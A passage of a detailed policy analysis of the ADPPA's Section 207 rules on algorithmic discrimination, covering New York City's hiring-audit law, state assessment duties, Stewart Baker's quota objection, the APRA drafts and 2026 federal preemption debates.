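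One of the Nexus article's three other criticisms was that the bill exempted government contractors and other service providers. This is wrong for the reported text. Earlier wording had exempted contractors, but the July substitute removed what *Changes Made in the AINS* calls an "unintended exception". IAPP's *Reviewing the House committee changes* describes the same correction, and The Nexus of Privacy had itself reported it in July. A contractor that runs an algorithm for a city can therefore be a large data holder and have to conduct yearly assessments.

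The article is right that Section 207 does not protect whistleblowers, and none of the bill's section headings mentions them. This omission matters more without auditors, because an employee may be the only person who knows that an assessment left something out. The article is also right that people could not opt out of automated decisions. Section 204 let them opt out of targeted advertising and of transfers of their data to third parties. A tenant could therefore have stopped the rental platform from targeting advertisements at her, but not from scoring her application.

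### Evidence from New York City

The ADPPA never took effect, but New York City has imposed a similar duty with the safeguards that critics wanted. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the results are public.

Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The missing reports do not prove that employers broke the law, since some may not have used such tools. Employers also had wide discretion to decide whether the law covered their tools, and outsiders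 could not easily check.

The state comptroller then audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The city agency had found one problem among 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations in the same group, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The agency had particular trouble when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

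The audits themselves can also miss bias. For tools that score candidates, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a statistical critique, argues that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job:

- 50 men score 90 and 50 score 30
- 50 women score 60 and 50 score 40

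The median is 50, and half of each group scores above it, so the audit shows equality. But if the employer interviews only people who score above 80, it will interview 50 men and no women.

The rules leave much else to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they do not settle how auditors get access to an algorithm, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed audits under the law and listed data reliability among the problems. They work for an audit firm that sells software for such audits, so they have an interest in better audits but also first-hand experience of auditing.

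New York's experience suggests that restoring the auditor would not have been enough to make Section 207(c) work. The ADPPA would also have let companies decide whether their algorithms were risky enough to assess, and the FTC would have had trouble noticing missing assessments. The FTC's job would have been easier than the city's in one respect, because large data holders are far fewer than employers and easier to identify.

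### State duties in December 2026

California and Colorado both require assessments. California's privacy agency adopted rules, effective January 1, 2026, that require a business to assess the risks before it starts using automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as decisions on housing, lending or jobs. The requirement applies only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, whereas the ADPPA also covered algorithms that help a person decide. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026, and their first submissions to the agency are due in April 2028. Californians' right to opt out of these automated decisions takes effect in January 2027.

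The Colorado Privacy Act has, since July 2023, required assessments of profiling that creates a foreseeable risk of unlawful disparate impact or certain other harms. The state's attorney general can demand to see them. Colorado's separate AI Act of 2024 set out broader yearly assessments, but the legislature postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026 while lawmakers argued over rewriting it.

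The ADPPA would probably have displaced California's and Colorado's privacy laws, but its filing requirement was stricter than theirs. California's agency receives summary information unless it asks for more, and Colorado's attorney general receives assessments only on request. The ADPPA would have required companies to send every assessment to the FTC. *Assessing the Assessments* (2025), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists routine submission to regulators and public access to assessments as components of an ideal law. Neither state requires public access, and the ADPPA would have let companies decide whether to provide it.

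## The quota objection and the removal of the provisions

The most forceful attack on Section 207 came from Stewart Baker, a Washington lawyer and former general counsel of the National Security Agency. In October 2022, while the ADPPA awaited a floor vote, he argued in *Stealth Quotas*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that the bill would push companies to build racial and gender quotas into their software. He renewed the argument in 2024 against the APRA, whose first draft kept much of Section 207. By late June, the drafters had removed every provision he objected to.

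### Baker's argument

Baker based his objection on the assessments, in which companies had to explain how they were mitigating harms, including disparate impact. He took this to mean that any gap between groups was a harm in itself, whether it came from recent discrimination or from history and individual choices. In 2024 he added, in *Congress is Preparing to Restore Quotas in College Admissions* (The Volokh Conspiracy), that the bill offered no business necessity defence. On his reading, if a swimming pool used a spreadsheet to rank lifeguard applicants by their swim test and minority applicants did badly, the pool would have to adjust the spreadsheet until the scores matched.

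Baker also argued that nobody can inspect a trained model and separate its legitimate reasons from its illegitimate ones, so engineers can judge it only by its results. If they dislike the results, they can retrain the model on invented data that describes a fairer world, or penalise it for producing the wrong demographic mix. Either way, he wrote, the model learns a quota and becomes less accurate. He imagined a university that trained a model on ten years of applications and the grades those students later earned. The model would be good at picking students who would earn high grades, and many of them would probably be Asian. The university would then have to retrain it until it recommended fewer Asian applicants.

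In Baker's view, a rejected applicant could do little about this because the exceptions for self-testing and for diversifying an applicant pool would protect the university. The applicant might never find out, since a software vendor would have retrained the model before selling it, and even the university might not know how much the model favoured some groups.

### What the text required

Baker wrote in 2022 that the ADPPA "expressly mandates the elimination of disparate impacts" in housing, education, employment and other fields. The reported text contains no such mandate. It would have required large data holders to describe the steps they had taken or would take to "mitigate" harms, and developers to evaluate algorithms "to reduce the risk of" them. A lender that narrowed a gap in approval rates from 20 points to 12 and explained why it stopped there could have complied. Baker quoted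 the milder wording accurately in 2024 but still concluded that the lifeguards' scores would have to be equal.

He also described disparate impact as any outcome in which benefits fail to reach a group in proportion to its share of society. Courts, however, usually compare the people a practice affects, such as Black and white loan applicants. Chiraag Bains, a civil rights lawyer, stresses in Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination* that a disparity is illegal only if the company cannot justify it. For instance, a warehouse could require workers to lift 50 pounds if the job demanded it, even though the rule excludes more women than men.

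Baker was right that the ADPPA did not state a business necessity defence. The Fair Housing Act does not state one either, but in *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court said that defendants must be able to justify their policies, partly because liability without that safeguard could lead them to adopt numerical quotas. The ADPPA's yearly assessments also had to address whether an algorithm was necessary and proportionate to its purpose, so companies could have argued business necessity there.

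The lifeguard example would have failed under the ADPPA for two further reasons. The bill excluded data that an employer collects from job applicants, and a spreadsheet that sorts swim times is probably too simple to be a covered algorithm. According to Baker, the APRA defined an algorithm much more broadly.

His argument is stronger as a claim about incentives. He quoted a 1989 Supreme Court opinion warning that liability for disparities could leave employers little choice but to hire by quota. Section 207 might have had a similar effect on a cautious company. It would have had to send its assessments to the FTC without knowing how large a gap in approval rates was allowed, or whether the ban covered unintentional discrimination at all, so equal rates would have been the safest result to report.

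The exceptions offered less protection than Baker suggested. In 2022 he wrote that discrimination would be legal if a company did it "to prevent or mitigate unlawful discrimination", but he left out the word "self-testing", which comes just before that phrase in the bill and limits the exception to tests. The diversity exception supported his claim better, since Harvard could have argued that its first-year class was a "participant pool". But both exceptions applied only to the ban in Section 207(a). The ADPPA did not amend the 1964 ban on race discrimination in federally funded programmes, under which Harvard lost its admissions case in 2023. The 1866 law on contracts would also still have applied to private businesses. The diversity exception would have mattered most for preferences that no other federal law forbids, such as an online shop's discounts for women.

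### Narrowing a gap without a quota

Developers can often make a model fairer without telling it what share of each group to select. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, part of a Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights report by Bains, describes a lawsuit against SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants. Its system did not properly account for housing vouchers, although housing authorities paid about 73% of the rent for tenants who had them. Black and Hispanic people make up a disproportionate share of voucher holders, so the error lowered their scores more often. Counting the vouchers would have made the scores fairer and more accurate.

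Baker accepted a version of this point in *Stealth quotas take a big step back in Congress* (The Volokh Conspiracy, May 2024), where he wrote that better cameras, lighting, software and training data had largely overcome face recognition's problems with darker skin. This weakens his earlier claim that engineers can correct a model only by imposing quotas on its results.

Other methods are closer to what he feared. In 2022 Meta settled a federal lawsuit over housing advertisements on Facebook by agreeing to add a second system that rebalances who sees the ads. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes the settlement and explains that the simpler remedy, removing race from the data, often fails because other data act as proxies for race.

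An invented example shows when removing a variable helps. A lender has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants, and 600 of the white applicants and 540 of the Black applicants have good payment records. Its model approves people who have a good record and have lived at the same address for three years. It approves 500 white and 270 Black applicants, 5% of whom later default. The lender then drops length of residence from the model.

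| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 27% | 5% |
| Residence dropped; it barely predicted default | 60% | 54% | 5.3% |
| Residence dropped; it predicted default well | 60% | 54% | 9.9% |
| Residence dropped; the model infers it from other data | 51% | 29% | about 5% |

In the second row, the lender accepts 370 more people, 6% of whom default. The gap shrinks from 23 points to 6 while the overall default rate barely changes, and the model uses neither anyone's race nor a target. In the third row, 20% of the additional borrowers default. The gap shrinks just as much, but the overall default rate nearly doubles, so the lender would have a strong case for keeping the variable.

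In the last row, the model uses other data, such as the age of a phone account, to infer who has moved recently, so it rejects almost the same people as before. The lender could look for a better predictor, such as rent payment history. If it found none, it could equalise the approval rates by setting a lower threshold for Black applicants, which is the kind of quota Baker had in mind.

How often real lenders fall in the second row is disputed. The Leadership Conference report relies on research on "model multiplicity", which finds that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models. One of them may produce a smaller gap, but developers have to look for it. The report's best evidence is Upstart, a lender whose independent monitor found that its model approved Black applicants at lower rates than others. The monitor identified less discriminatory versions and judged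 the loss of accuracy too small to matter in practice. Upstart disagreed and kept its model. The case suggests that a fairer model can be nearly as accurate, but that a company may still refuse to adopt it unless the law requires it to.

If the lender in the example chooses the second model because the gap is smaller, there is also a legal difficulty, because race then influences the choice of model, though not any applicant's score. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had intentionally discriminated when it threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of racial disparities. The Harvard chapter acknowledges that *Ricci* and the Harvard admissions decision cast doubt on laws that require companies to correct unequal results, but notes that *Ricci* allowed employers to consider fairness to racial groups while designing a test. On that reading,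 a developer could compare models before release, and a company that found a problem later could change its model for future applicants.

The dispute mattered well beyond the ADPPA. Of the 75 state and federal bills from 2022 to 2024 that the chapter surveyed, 44 expressly targeted bias in AI. About 82% of the bills concerned with discrimination regulated the results of AI systems, typically through tests or audits.

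Baker proposed a stricter rule for the APRA. It would have barred developers from using race, sex or similar traits to affect an algorithm's results, except to correct proven discrimination in its data, and then only if they notified the people who lost out. The lender could still have dropped length of residence because it barely predicted default, but probably not to narrow the gap.

### Three drafts in three months

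Cathy McMorris Rodgers, by then chair of the House committee, released the first APRA draft with Maria Cantwell in April 2024. Cantwell had never supported the ADPPA, so her backing removed a major obstacle. The draft kept the ban, the design evaluations and the yearly assessments, and still listed disparate impact among the harms.

The APRA also went further than Section 207. According to The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed*, the bill required large data holders to obtain assessments from independent third parties if they used algorithms for consequential decisions. It let people opt out of such decisions. Baker thought the opt-out nearly useless, because a Harvard applicant who opted out would face human reviewers who might hold the choice against him.

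A second draft appeared in May, a day before a subcommittee considered the bill. According to Baker, it kept the ban and its exceptions but no longer mentioned disparate impact. It still required companies to assess and mitigate harm to individuals or groups "on the basis of protected characteristics", and Baker expected regulators to read quotas into the word "groups". He noted that nobody had explained the change. The subcommittee sent the bill to the full committee, although several members had asked for further revisions.

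The third draft became public on June 20, a week before the full committee was due to vote. It omitted the ban, the assessments and the opt-out, which had taken up 13 of the previous draft's 174 pages.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Stealth Quotas Bite the Dust*, Baker called this a complete victory. He had no doubt that some committee members and staff, though he didn't know which, had read his posts and changed the bill in response. The second and third drafts each followed one of his posts, which fits his account, but nobody on the committee confirmed it. Joe Jones, of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, suspected "horse trading" and told The Record that adding too much to a bill can delay it. He also thought the new draft had won over Frank Pallone, who had sponsored the ADPPA and its civil rights provisions. Spokespeople for Pallone and McMorris Rodgers did not respond to The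 Record.

The deletion turned civil rights groups against the bill. On June 25, more than fifty organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, wrote to McMorris Rodgers and Pallone. In The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024), they asked the committee to postpone its vote and restore the provisions, and said the bill should not advance otherwise. They also objected that the drafters had not consulted any of the affected groups.

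The committee cancelled the meeting. Bains attributes this to the groups' objections, but they may not have been the only reason, since Baker had predicted a fight among Republicans over the bill that same week. The APRA never reached a committee vote.

### The retreat from disparate impact

Since 2025 the federal government has been trying to end disparate impact enforcement. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to give it low priority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November to stop recognising disparate impact in lending, and in December the Justice Department repealed its rules against unintentional discrimination in federally funded programmes.

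An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so states and individuals can still bring cases. In July 2025, according to the Leadership Conference report, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and test its models for disparate impact after the Massachusetts attorney general alleged that its AI disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers. If Section 207 had been law, the FTC would probably not have pursued such cases in these years, and referring them to other federal agencies would have achieved little, but state attorneys general could have acted on their own.

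The closest successor to Section 207 is the AI Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356), which Democrats Yvette Clarke and Edward Markey introduced in December 2025. It is a civil rights bill for algorithms and does not include general privacy rules.

| | Section 207, reported text | AI Civil Rights Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on discrimination | Covers uses of personal data, with or without an algorithm | Covers algorithms in consequential decisions, including hiring |
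| Disparate impact | Not mentioned in the ban | Banned unless the company can justify it |
| Evaluation before release | By the developer | By an independent auditor if harm is plausible |
| Yearly assessment | By large data holders, of their own algorithms | By companies that use the algorithms, with an independent auditor if they find harm |
| Public summary | Optional | Required |
| Private lawsuits | Over the ban only | Over the testing duties too |
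| State privacy and AI laws | Mostly displaced | Left in place |

The bill defines disparate impact as an *unjustified* difference, which answers Baker's complaint about business necessity but would not satisfy his objection to shaping algorithms by their effects on groups. Neither chamber has voted on the bill.

### Privacy and preemption in 2026

According to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero's *SECURE Data Act*, Brett Guthrie, the new Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, set up a privacy working group in February 2025, and its leader, fellow Republican John Joyce, introduced the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413) on April 22, 2026. Brookings' *Springtime in Washington means its time for another round* (2026) describes the bill as a sharp departure from the earlier bipartisan bills.

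The SECURE Data Act would let people opt out of profiling that leads to decisions with legal effects, which the ADPPA did not. It has no private right of action, and it would displace all state laws related to its provisions. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), Pallone said at a hearing on June 3 that the bill would invalidate state civil rights laws. The ADPPA had expressly spared those laws. The SECURE Data Act had not become law by December 2026.

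A separate campaign in Congress aims to displace state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them. *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate*, from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, urged senators to remove the ban. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). In December, Trump issued an executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal funds. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order*, Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference objected to blocking local protections when no federal safeguards existed.

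The main bipartisan proposal of 2026 is narrower. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would displace state laws on AI development for three years. It would regulate the developers of the most powerful models but not directly cover most companies that use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). The draft would therefore probably impose no duties on a lender that scored applicants with an ordinary model, although Section 207 would have covered that lender.

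More than 130 groups opposed the draft. Their letter, Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026), predicted that companies would claim that nearly any state AI law, including civil rights laws, regulated "development". Even if those claims failed, the cost of fighting them might deter a state attorney general with a small budget. The word "development" is broad enough to support such claims, because a state law that required developers to test hiring software for bias would regulate how they built it, even though its purpose was to protect applicants.

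By mid-September, no AI bill had enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Cantwell still opposed replacing state laws with a weak federal standard.

Civil rights groups have also hardened their position. In July 2026 thirty organisations asked a House Democratic commission on AI for disparate impact liability for both developers and users of AI, independent audits, a private right of action and no preemption of state law (The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission*, 2026). In 2022 the Leadership Conference had praised the ADPPA even though it would have displaced most state privacy laws.
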